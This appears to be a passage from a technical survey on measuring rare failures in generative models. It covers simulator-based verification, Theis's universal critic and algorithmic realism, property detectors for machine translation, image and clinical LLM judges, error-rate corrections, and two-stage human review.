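In a simulator, the computer knows what is in the scene because it drew the scene. Girard-Satabin, Chihani and colleagues (2019), in *CAMUS*, use this to avoid defining a pedestrian. The simulator g takes a list of parameters s, such as the weather and the number and positions of pedestrians, and draws the image g(s). A pedestrian is then whatever pattern of pixels the simulator draws for a pedestrian. If p is the car's vision system, engineers can state exactly what it has to do:

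for every s, p(g(s)) = s

The vision system must recover the parameters from the image. A looser version permits small errors or covers only the parameters that matter. Software for mathematical proofs could in principle check this requirement for every scene the simulator can draw, including those nobody has generated.

The only example in *CAMUS* uses tiny black-and-white images in which each obstacle is one white pixel. A neural network has to signal a change of direction whenever an obstacle appears in the bottom half. Even a 9-by-9 image has about 2.4 × 10²⁴ possible versions, too many to test one by one. The abstract reports a proof that the network never misses an obstacle, but the experiments section leaves the results to a later version.

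Any such proof applies only to simulated scenes. Girard-Satabin and colleagues say that the simulated images must look real and cover enough different situations. The first requirement brings back the original question, because someone has to decide whether the simulated pedestrians look real. For the second, they describe a fatal crash in which a car's camera failed to distinguish a white truck from a bright sky. A proof would cover this combination if the simulator could vary both the truck's colour and the brightness of the sky, but it can't cover a situation that the simulator's designers left out.

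The method is also less useful for image generators than for cars. An evaluator could use a simulator to test a detector of malformed pedestrians. But an image from a generator has no list of true parameters, so the evaluator has nothing to compare the detector's output with.

### Probability and typicality

Theis (2024), in *What makes an image realistic*, defines an image as realistic if it is a plausible random draw from P, a probability distribution that describes how the real images came about. The definition does not mention objects or parts, and whether an image meets it depends on the choice of P. A scan of a handwritten digit is realistic if P describes handwriting, but not if P describes holiday photographs.

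The probability P(x) of an image x fails as a measure of realism, even though it is the obvious choice. Theis shows why with coin tosses. If a coin lands heads 51% of the time, the single most probable sequence of 1,000 tosses is 1,000 heads. It is about 330 million times as probable as any particular sequence with 510 heads, yet anyone who saw it would suspect a fault. People actually see sequences with about 510 heads because there are so many of them. Similarly, models of natural photographs often give a high probability to a picture that is all one colour.

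Counting the heads would expose the run of 1,000, but it would miss a sequence that alternates between heads and tails. Adding a test for every possible pattern would make every sequence fail, because each sequence matches the pattern that describes exactly that sequence, and a match with any particular pattern of this kind is extremely improbable.

*Typicality* is a better attempt. For a long random sequence x, −log₂ P(x), measured in bits, is nearly always close to its average value, the *entropy* of P, and sequences for which it is close are called typical. With the 51% coin, the entropy of 1,000 tosses is 999.7 bits, but −log₂ P for 1,000 heads is only 971.4 bits, so a strict test of typicality would reject 1,000 heads. With a fair coin, however, −log₂ P is exactly 1,000 bits for every sequence of 1,000 tosses, so they are all typical, including 1,000 heads.

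Both measures assume that P produced x. An evaluator wants to know whether it did, which requires comparing P with other explanations of the image.

### The universal critic

Theis makes this comparison with a score that he calls the *universal critic*:

U(x) = −log₂ P(x) − K(x)

K(x) is the *Kolmogorov complexity* of x, the length in bits of the shortest computer program that outputs x. The first term is roughly the number of bits needed to encode x with a code designed for P. If a much shorter program can produce x, then x contains a pattern that P doesn't explain, and U is large. A large U therefore means that the image is unrealistic.

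For 1,000 tosses of a fair coin that all land heads, the first term is 1,000 bits. A program that prints "heads" 1,000 times is very short, and if it takes 50 bits, U is 950. A typical random sequence has no description much shorter than itself, so its U is around zero or below. A sequence that alternates heads and tails scores about as high as 1,000 heads, without anyone having to choose a test for alternation in advance.

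The score also has a Bayesian interpretation. Up to a constant, K(x) is −log₂ of the probability of x under a mixture of all the distributions that a computer can calculate, with more weight on the simpler ones. If these weights are the evaluator's prior beliefs about which distribution produced x, then seeing x multiplies the probability that P produced it by 2^(−U(x)). At U(x) = 10, that probability falls to about a thousandth of its prior value.

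Real images rarely get high scores. *The Rate-Distortion-Perception Trade-Off with Algorithmic Realism* (Hamdi, Wagner and Gündüz, 2025) defines a critic as any score δ for which 2^δ averages at most 1 over real images. U meets this condition, so at most one real image in 2^C scores C or more. With a cutoff of 30 bits, fewer than one real image in a billion would fail, which is the kind of false-alarm rate a detector of rare failures needs.

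U is also sensitive to faults. For any alternative source Q that a computer can calculate,

U(x) ≥ log₂(Q(x)/P(x)) − log₂(1/π_Q)

where π_Q is the weight of Q in the mixture. The first term on the right is the evidence that x came from Q instead of P. The second is a penalty for the complexity of Q, roughly the length of its description. An evaluator who knew in advance how a generator goes wrong could therefore do better than U only by the amount of this penalty.

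The penalty depends partly on the programming language. The choice of language makes little difference for a fault that provides 1,000 bits of evidence, but it can hide one that provides only 10. The critic can also rate an image as unrealistic because of details no person would notice, such as a regular pattern in the last binary digit of each pixel value. Theis accepts that passing the critic's test is sufficient but not necessary for an image to look right to people.

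### Rare faults and average divergence

Researchers more often define realism for a whole generator. They compare Q, the distribution of its outputs, with P. A standard comparison is the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*, D(Q‖P), which is the average of log₂(Q(x)/P(x)) over the generator's outputs. It is zero only if the two distributions are identical. (FID compares distributions of image features in a cruder way.) Theis shows that the average of U over the generator's outputs is close to this divergence if the generator is simple to describe:

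D(Q‖P) − log₂(1/π_Q) ≤ average U ≤ D(Q‖P)

The lower bound holds because the mixture behind K includes Q with weight π_Q. The upper bound holds because no distribution predicts Q's outputs better, on average, than Q itself. If a faulty program always outputs 1,000 heads, its divergence from a fair coin is 1,000 bits and the penalty is small, so the average U must be close to 1,000.

The bounds can be far apart for a generator that has memorised its training photographs. For example, a generator might store a million photographs, each of which takes a million bits to encode, and output one at random. P would almost never produce those exact photographs, so the divergence is nearly a million bits per image. But a description of the generator has to include all the photographs, which takes about a trillion bits, so the lower bound is far below zero and uninformative. The memorised photographs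 count as realistic under U. Theis considers this right, because nobody could tell a single stored photograph from a new one.

A critic that is given several outputs at once can do better. A batch of 1,200 outputs from this generator has about an even chance of containing the same photograph twice, which would almost never happen with new photographs. As the batch grows, the penalty per image shrinks and the average score approaches the divergence.

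The next derivation is original and doesn't come from Theis's paper. Let a fraction ε of a generator's outputs come from a faulty distribution R and the rest from the true distribution P, so that Q = (1 − ε)P + εR. The Kullback–Leibler divergence is convex, which means that the divergence of a mixture is at most the weighted average of the divergences of its parts. The divergence of P from itself is zero, so

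D(Q‖P) ≤ (1 − ε) × 0 + ε × D(R‖P) = ε × D(R‖P)

With ε = 10⁻⁴ and D(R‖P) = 1,000 bits, the divergence is at most 0.1 bits. As with FID, a faint colour cast in every image could easily increase it more than these failures do. The faulty generator's average U is also at most 0.1 bits, by the upper bound above.

Each faulty image may still be obvious on its own. If R is simple to describe, its images have an average U close to 1,000 bits, while fewer than one real image in a billion reaches 30 bits. A sample of 100,000 outputs would contain about ten faulty images, and an evaluator who could compute U would find them among the highest scores.

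The same arithmetic applies to tests in which people guess whether an image is real or generated. Theis notes that the best possible observer guesses correctly with probability ½ + ½ × (total variation distance), where the distance measures how much the distributions of real and generated images differ, from 0 to 1. For the generator above, the distance is at most ε, so this observer would be right at most 50.005% of the time. A generator can therefore pass such a test almost perfectly and still produce a severe failure once in 10,000 images.

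### Approximating the shortest program

No program can compute K(x) for every x. If one could, another program could use it to go through all strings in order and print the first one whose complexity exceeds a million bits. That second program might be only a few thousand bits long, yet it would have printed a string that no program under a million bits can print, which is a contradiction.

We can still find upper limits on K, because any program that outputs x is at least as long as the shortest one. A compressed file together with the software that unpacks it is such a program. Replacing K(x) with the compressed file's size, C(x), gives −log₂ P(x) − C(x), which can underestimate U but can't overestimate it by more than a fixed amount.

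Theis cites a 2020 experiment in which Serrà and colleagues did this with PNG, a common image format. Researchers had found that a model trained on one collection of images often gives higher probabilities to images from another collection. This problem almost disappeared when Serrà and colleagues compared the model's probabilities with the PNG file sizes.

Suppose a model needs 10,000 bits to encode a small photograph and 3,000 bits for a plain grey square. By probability alone, the square looks more realistic because it takes fewer bits. If PNG needs 18,000 bits for the photograph and 800 for the square, subtracting PNG's bits from the model's gives scores of −8,000 for the photograph and 2,200 for the square. Lower scores mean more realistic images, so the photograph now correctly ranks above the square.

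Similar evidence comes from score distillation sampling, which uses an image generator to guide the creation of 3D objects from text. Theis points out that the version that works well effectively compares the probability of an image given its description with its probability under all possible descriptions. Results were blurry without this comparison and best when it was given a very large weight. This supports scoring images by a ratio of probabilities, though it doesn't test whether such scores can find rare faults.

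PNG is a weak substitute for the shortest program. It finds flat areas and repetition, but a hand with six fingers compresses about as well as one with five. It would also compress an image made from the digits of pi no better than random static, although a short program can generate those digits.

In practice, P is also an approximation, another generative model whose probabilities are likely to be least reliable for unusual images. A real photograph of a rare event could get a very high score because the model's training data included almost nothing like it. The limit on false alarms doesn't prevent this, since it applies only to images drawn from the P used in the formula. Theis says that universal critics are not immediately practical and that finding good approximations is the most important open question.

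### Algorithmic realism in image compression

Most of the later theory concerns lossy compression, in which an encoder discards detail to shrink an image and a decoder reconstructs it. Engineers traditionally try to minimise *distortion*, such as the average squared error per pixel, but this tends to produce blurry images. Theorists therefore also required the distribution of reconstructed images to match that of the originals.

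Hamdi and colleagues object to this requirement for two reasons. It defines realism only for the whole collection, so it doesn't say what it means for one image to be realistic. It also implies that the encoder and decoder should share a large supply of random numbers, which no practical system has been found to need. Without randomness, a decoder that receives R bits can produce at most 2^R different images, usually far too few to match the variety of the originals.

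Their alternative, *algorithmic realism*, uses critics like Theis's. For every critic that a computer can at least approximate from below, the average score must stay below some finite limit as the images get larger. One such critic measures the longest run of heads in a sequence of coin tosses. In 1,000 fair tosses this is usually about 10, but people who invent "random" sequences make their runs too short. The alternating sequence has the right number of heads but fails this test badly.

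Hamdi and colleagues prove that a compression scheme without any randomness can satisfy all these critics at once. It needs no more bits for a given level of distortion than the best scheme that matches the distribution with unlimited shared randomness. This holds as long as the number of images a critic inspects together grows more slowly than exponentially with image size. They also prove that if that number grows faster than the number of possible images, the new requirement is equivalent to matching the distribution, and shared randomness becomes useful again. This would explain why engineers haven't needed shared randomness, since no person inspects batches that large.

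These theorems treat an image as a long sequence of independent symbols, but real pixels aren't independent. A third theorem drops this assumption and gives limits for images of a fixed size. Its term B²/2^R bounds the chance that two images in a batch of B compress to the same R-bit message. For 1,000 images and 20-bit messages, this bound is about 0.95, so the batch given to a critic might well contain a repeated reconstruction. For 100-bit messages, the bound is practically zero.

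Algorithmic realism also allows rare failures, because it scores single images but limits only their average score. The paper doesn't discuss this. By definition, a critic's score for a sequence of n fair coin tosses can't exceed n bits. If a scheme outputs all heads once in every n reconstructions, those failures add at most n/n = 1 bit to the average score, however large n is. At n = 1,000,000, a scheme could therefore ruin one in a million reconstructions and still meet the requirement for every critic that scores single reconstructions.

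Hamdi and Gündüz's *Lossy Compression, Realism, and Coordination* (August 2026) is an overview that restates the earlier results and proves no new theorem about realism. It proposes using the same critics for a different problem, in which two agents, such as search drones, have to coordinate their actions through short messages. It remains an open question how much randomness the agents would need to share for a given size of the batch that a critic inspects.

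### Realistic but wrong

Hamdi and Gündüz point out that a decoder can achieve perfect realism without receiving any information about the original image, by picking a high-quality image at random from a fixed database. Such a decoder could reconstruct a patient's chest X-ray as a flawless X-ray of someone else.

The same is true of image generators. In Chen and colleagues' test, the red tomato was probably a more realistic picture than the pink one they had asked for. An unusual feature may also provide little evidence against P. If one in 10,000 real photographs of hands shows six fingers, then six fingers on an otherwise flawless hand provide at most log₂(10,000) ≈ 13 bits of evidence that the image isn't real. That is well below the 30-bit cutoff, even if the user asked for an ordinary hand.

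An evaluator can include the request in the definition by letting P describe pairs of requests and images. A healthy X-ray paired with the request "broken rib" would then count as unrealistic if such pairs are rare in the real data. Hamdi and Gündüz describe a similar requirement for compression, where the reconstruction must fit other information the decoder already has.

However, this counts an image as correct whenever it resembles what usually accompanies the request, including common mistakes. If a tenth of the photographs labelled as an edible mushroom show a poisonous lookalike, a generated picture of the poisonous one adds only log₂(10), or about 3.3 bits, to the score, even though someone who used the picture to identify mushrooms could die.

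In compression, the evaluator can also compare the result with the original, but distortion is an average over pixels. Suppose a photograph of a medicine label has a million pixels, and the decoder changes the dose from 4 to 9 by altering 200 of them. With pixel values between 0 and 1, this adds at most 0.0002 to the average squared error. The new digit can be sharp, so the image would still look realistic.

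## What can partial specifications and imperfect judges establish?

An evaluator can require that a 4 on a medicine label stays a 4 without being able to define a realistic image or a correct sentence. Raunak and colleagues propose building evaluation on requirements like this one. They write exact specifications for single properties, without defining "good translation", and run a *detector* for each property on a very large number of outputs. A detector is a program that reads one input and its output and reports whether the output violates the specification.

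### Checking one property at a time

Raunak and colleagues set four requirements for this kind of evaluation:

- It must measure single outputs, not whole collections.
- It must need only inputs and no reference answers, so that it can cover enough text to find rare errors.
- It must not rely on a stored list of test cases, because each version of a model makes different errors.
- It must avoid false alarms, so that people can trust the counts.

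In their main example, an English sentence reminds students to stay 6 feet apart. Google's German translation has "6 Meter", which more than triples the distance. Raunak, Post and Menezes (2022), in *SALTED*, describe seven detectors that they built for English–German translation:

| Detector | A correct translation |
|---|---|
| Physical units | keeps the same unit |
| Currencies | keeps the same currency |
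| Large numbers | doesn't turn "trillions" into "millions" |
| Web terms | copies web addresses unchanged |
| Numerical values | keeps each number, apart from its format |
| Coverage | covers everything in the source |
| Hallucinations | adds nothing unrelated to the source |

A specification can reject correct translations. If a model translates "10 miles" as "16 km", the units detector counts it as an error, because the team doesn't trust translation models to do arithmetic reliably.

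This detector uses a table of English units and their acceptable German translations. It flags a sentence that contains a listed unit if the translation contains none of that unit's listed equivalents. In the first version, 72 of 100 flagged sentences had real errors. The false alarms included idioms such as "missed by a mile", so the team restricted the detector to units that follow a number, which raised the figure to 94. After they added missing translations, such as "Morgen" for acres, it reached 100.

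The strict criteria that produce this precision also miss errors. The coverage detector flags a sentence of fewer than 50 tokens only if more than ten of its content words have no counterpart in the translation, so it would miss the paper's example of a coverage error, "My friend Bob" translated as "Mi amigo". When nearly all the flags are right, their count is a lower limit on the number of errors, which could be much higher.

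In translations of 100,000 sentences, the detectors flagged 318 from Google, 54 from Amazon and 25 from Microsoft. They flagged 1,226 in a million (about 0.12%) from the winner of a 2021 translation competition. These systems are too old for the rates to apply to current ones. On fresh text, people confirmed 186 of 191 flags. Only four of the 191 flags were for currency errors and one was for a hallucination, too few to show that those two detectors are precise.

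A general quality score found almost none of the unit errors. The team ranked a million translations with COMET-QE, a neural network that scores translation quality, and checked where 100 of the unit errors in them fell. Only three were among the 100,000 lowest-scoring translations. A random ranking would have put about ten there.

The detectors can also help developers find and reduce errors. The team created about 204,000 new sentences by replacing units in ordinary sentences with others of the same type, and these exposed 4,503 errors in their own model. They then trained the model further on a mixture that included 20,000 examples with correct units. Flagged unit errors fell from 19 to two in 100,000 sentences, and the model's average translation score stayed the same.

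### Judging images with questions

A narrow check, such as Fu and colleagues' finger counter, also works for some image faults, but most need a more flexible judge. In *FineGRAIN*, Hayes, Goldblum and colleagues (2025) define 27 types of failure, such as the wrong number of objects, a colour on the wrong object and misspelled text. They wrote 25 to 30 prompts for each type and gave them to five image generators. People then labelled every image as a success or a failure.

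The automatic judge works in three steps:

1. A language model turns the prompt into a question suited to the failure type. For a prompt asking for three dogs, the question is how many dogs the image contains.
2. A vision-language model, which can read images, answers the question.
3. The language model compares the answer with the prompt and decides whether the image failed.

The question about dogs leaves out the number three because, for some failure types, the vision-language model was more likely to judge an image correct when it also received the original prompt.

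On prompts where at least one generator succeeded and at least one failed, the judge agreed with people on 67.4% of images. VQAScore, an earlier automatic score, agreed on 57.7%. In a separate test across all 27 types, three vision-language models agreed with people 74% to 77% of the time. People labelled about two-thirds of all the images as failures, so a judge that called every image a failure would have been right about 67% of the time on the full set, which makes these figures less impressive than they look.

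Hayes and colleagues report near-human performance for the judge on counting objects and on long text. But people labelled every image in those two categories as a failure, so the result doesn't show that the judge can recognise a success. A judge this inaccurate can help compare generators on common faults, but it can't measure a fault that occurs once in 10,000 images.

### A trained network as the definition

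Xie, Kersting and Neider (2022), in *Neuro-Symbolic Verification of Deep Neural Networks*, propose using a trained network in place of a definition nobody can write. Suppose a network f controls a car, and engineers want it to brake at stop signs. They train a second network g, the *specification network*, only to recognise stop signs. The requirement is then

if g(image) = "yes", then f(image) = "decelerate"

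The requirement that f brake whenever g detects a sign is exact, so verification software can try to prove that f meets it for every possible image. If the proof succeeds, the car's network f can miss a sign only where g also misses it, so f's miss rate is at most g's.

The network g can fail too, and showing that it rarely does takes as much testing as showing the same for f. The proof is still useful, because engineers can measure g once and use it to check many versions of f. But the proof can't reveal a blind spot that both networks share. If neither network learned to recognise signs covered in snow, the requirement holds for those images even though the car doesn't brake.

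Xie and colleagues therefore advise training g on different data from f, and preferably with a different design. That should reduce shared errors, but Knight and Leveson's experiment suggests it won't eliminate them.

### Code tests and machine-checked proofs

In a few domains, such as code, software can check outputs exactly. A code test runs a program on a chosen input and checks the result, but it gives no guarantee about other inputs and covers only the property the tester thought of. For example, a test that checks only whether a sorting function's output is in ascending order would pass a function that always returns an empty list.

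A machine-checked proof can cover infinitely many cases. The theorem and its proof are written in a formal language such as Lean, and a small program checks every step. A model can produce a thousand bad proofs for each good one, and the checker will reject the bad ones. Unless the checker has bugs, the model's failure rate affects only how many attempts it takes to find a proof.

Much mathematics has no formal proof yet. In October 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, described in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* (2026). Many came with Lean proofs. OpenAI warned that the results without formal proofs could contain errors, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes 722 maths papers written by a model it has not released* (2026). Mathematicians have to check those results by reading them.

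A proof checker also doesn't check whether the formal statement expresses what its author meant. The unproven twin prime conjecture holds that infinitely many pairs of primes differ by two. If someone formalised it but left out the condition that the primes differ by two, Lean would accept a proof using Euclid's argument that there are infinitely many primes. If a theorem's conditions contradict each other, any conclusion follows. Someone therefore has to read the statement and the definitions it uses, though this is usually much less work than checking a long proof.

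### When false alarms outnumber failures

Medical advice and conversation have no exact check of this kind, so evaluators mostly use people or language models as judges. A judge's *sensitivity* is the share of real failures it flags, and its *false alarm rate* is the share of acceptable outputs it flags.

Suppose a model fails once in 10,000 outputs, and a judge has a sensitivity of 90% and a false alarm rate of 0.1%. In a million outputs, the judge flags 90 of the 100 failures and about 1,000 of the 999,900 acceptable outputs. Only about 8% of its flags are correct, and it flags 0.109% of all outputs, about 11 times the true failure rate.

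Raising sensitivity to 100% would add only ten correct flags, so reducing false alarms matters much more. Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues reached the same conclusion at Pinterest, where a language model labels posts that may break the site's rules (*Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, 2026). When one post in 1,000 breaks a rule, a false alarm rate of 0.1% makes about half of all flags wrong.

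An evaluator who knows both error rates can correct for them:

failure rate = (share flagged − false alarm rate) / (sensitivity − false alarm rate)

Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978 for medical screening, and *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends it for language-model judges. In the example, it gives (0.00109 − 0.001) / (0.9 − 0.001), or one in 10,000, which is correct. But a small mistake about the false alarm rate ruins the estimate:

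| Assumed false alarm rate | Estimated failures per 10,000 outputs |
|---|---|
| 0.08% | 3.2 |
| 0.09% | 2.1 |
| 0.10% (correct) | 1.0 |
| 0.11% | below zero |

*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) uses the correction to estimate how often reviewers raise similar points and replaces negative estimates with zero. In an estimate of a rare failure's rate, a zero produced this way isn't evidence that the model is safe.

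People would have to label about 384,000 acceptable outputs to estimate the false alarm rate to within 0.01 percentage points with 95% confidence. Even then, the corrected estimate of the failure rate could be anywhere from zero to about twice the true rate. A random sample of the same size would contain about 38 failures, and counting them would give an estimate about 3.5 times as precise.

It is therefore better to start from the human labels and use the judge to refine them. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) describes a method of this kind, PPI++:

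estimate = failure rate in the human-labelled sample + λ × (share flagged in all outputs − share flagged in the human-labelled sample)

The evaluator chooses λ to make the estimate as precise as possible. If the human-labelled sample contains unusually many flagged outputs, the second term lowers the estimate. In the example, though, most flags are false alarms, so even unlimited judge labels would reduce the variance by only about 7%.

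The same paper notes that evaluators can reuse measured error rates for another model only if the judge makes errors at the same rates on both. Suppose a new model fails exactly as often as the old one, but its style raises the judge's false alarm rate from 0.10% to 0.11%. An evaluator who still used 0.10% would conclude that failures had doubled.

### Language-model judges and severe errors

Measuring a judge's sensitivity requires labelled failures, which also make detection possible in Karbasi and colleagues' theory. A random sample contains few failures, so researchers often plant errors. In *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?*, Ghafouri (2026) planted errors in runs by agents that work with simulated patient records. Each of the 416 faulty runs was a copy of a correct run with one error added, such as a dose ten times too high or a skipped laboratory test. Six openly available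 language models judged the faulty and correct runs separately.

When given the full record of each run, the judges caught 71% to 96% of the errors and wrongly flagged 1% to 14% of the correct runs. Ghafouri calculates that if one run in 100 contained an error, only 25% of the strongest judge's warnings would be right. By the same calculation, if one run in 10,000 contained an error, about one warning in 300 would be right.

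Twelve of the planted errors were in the most severe class, which covers permanent harm and death. Five judges caught all 12. The sixth, MedGemma, a medical version of the general model Gemma 3, missed four of nine tenfold overdoses. Catching all 12 is encouraging, but a judge that did so could still miss 22% of such errors. Fixed rules, not clinicians, determined each error's severity.

The judges were worst at noticing when an agent misreported a value from the patient's record, catching about half of these errors. Ghafouri read the explanations for 40 wrong "safe" verdicts and found that nine acknowledged the contradiction. In those cases, the judge had detected the error but hadn't treated it as unsafe, so clearer instructions might help.

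The study also supports combining judges with partial specifications. A rule-based checker caught all 38 skipped laboratory tests but none of the 60 wrong clinical codes, while a majority of the judges caught all 60 wrong codes and 36 of the 38 skipped tests. Overall, the checker caught 71% of the errors, the majority of judges caught 87%, and the two together caught 97%. However, using both means accepting false alarms from both. The study can't show how many the checker would add, because Ghafouri included only correct runs that had already passed the checker.

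Planted errors may be easier to find than natural ones. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) tests judges on AI-written clinical notes. One judge scored 0.939 at recognising false statements that the researchers constructed and 0.827 on errors that physicians curated. Omissions were much harder to detect. The best configurations caught 24.6% of planted omissions at a false alarm rate of 2.7%, or 36.9% at a rate of 6.2%.

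### Two-stage checking

If people review every flagged output, the judge's false alarms take up reviewers' time but no longer inflate the failure count. In the example, reviewers would read about 1,090 outputs instead of a million and confirm 90 failures, which the developer could then study. But they would not see the ten failures that the judge missed, and the evaluator wouldn't know how many there were.

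Reviewing only flagged outputs can miss every defect. *Catching One in Five* (Zhang, Wang and Lei, 2026) studied an agent that takes food and drink orders. Its automatic quality gate failed none of 100 conversations, though people found 23 defects in them. In later tests, the judge's notes often described problems, but the developers had never connected those notes to the gate, which responded only to crashes and a few fixed checks. The correction formula can't help either, because with no flags its estimate is zero or less whatever the true failure rate is.

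In a second stage, people therefore need to review a random sample of the outputs that the judge did not flag. Suppose they review 30,000 and find no failures. By the 3/n rule, at most one in 10,000 unflagged outputs is a failure, with 95% confidence, so the judge missed at most about 100 failures in the million outputs. With the 90 confirmed failures, the total is between 90 and 190, or 0.9 to 1.9 per 10,000. Without the judge, a random sample of 30,000 outputs would typically contain three failures, which gives an interval of 0.2 to 2.9 per 10,000.

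Evaluators can use importance sampling to make the random sample more efficient. Dobi and colleagues choose posts in proportion to their views and a risk score, which made rule-breaking posts 6 to 11 times as common as in a sample chosen by views alone. A language model labels the posts, and people check a random subset of its labels. If the measured rate suddenly changes, experts also review the flagged posts that affect the estimate most.

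These calculations assume that the human reviewers are always right. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* cites a study in which physicians reviewed clinical notes without the source document and caught only about a quarter to a third of planted omissions. If reviewers catch 30% of failures, 30,000 apparently clean outputs support an upper limit of 3.3 missed failures per 10,000 instead of one. Reviewers with the source document should do better, and the evaluator can check this by planting known failures among the outputs they review.
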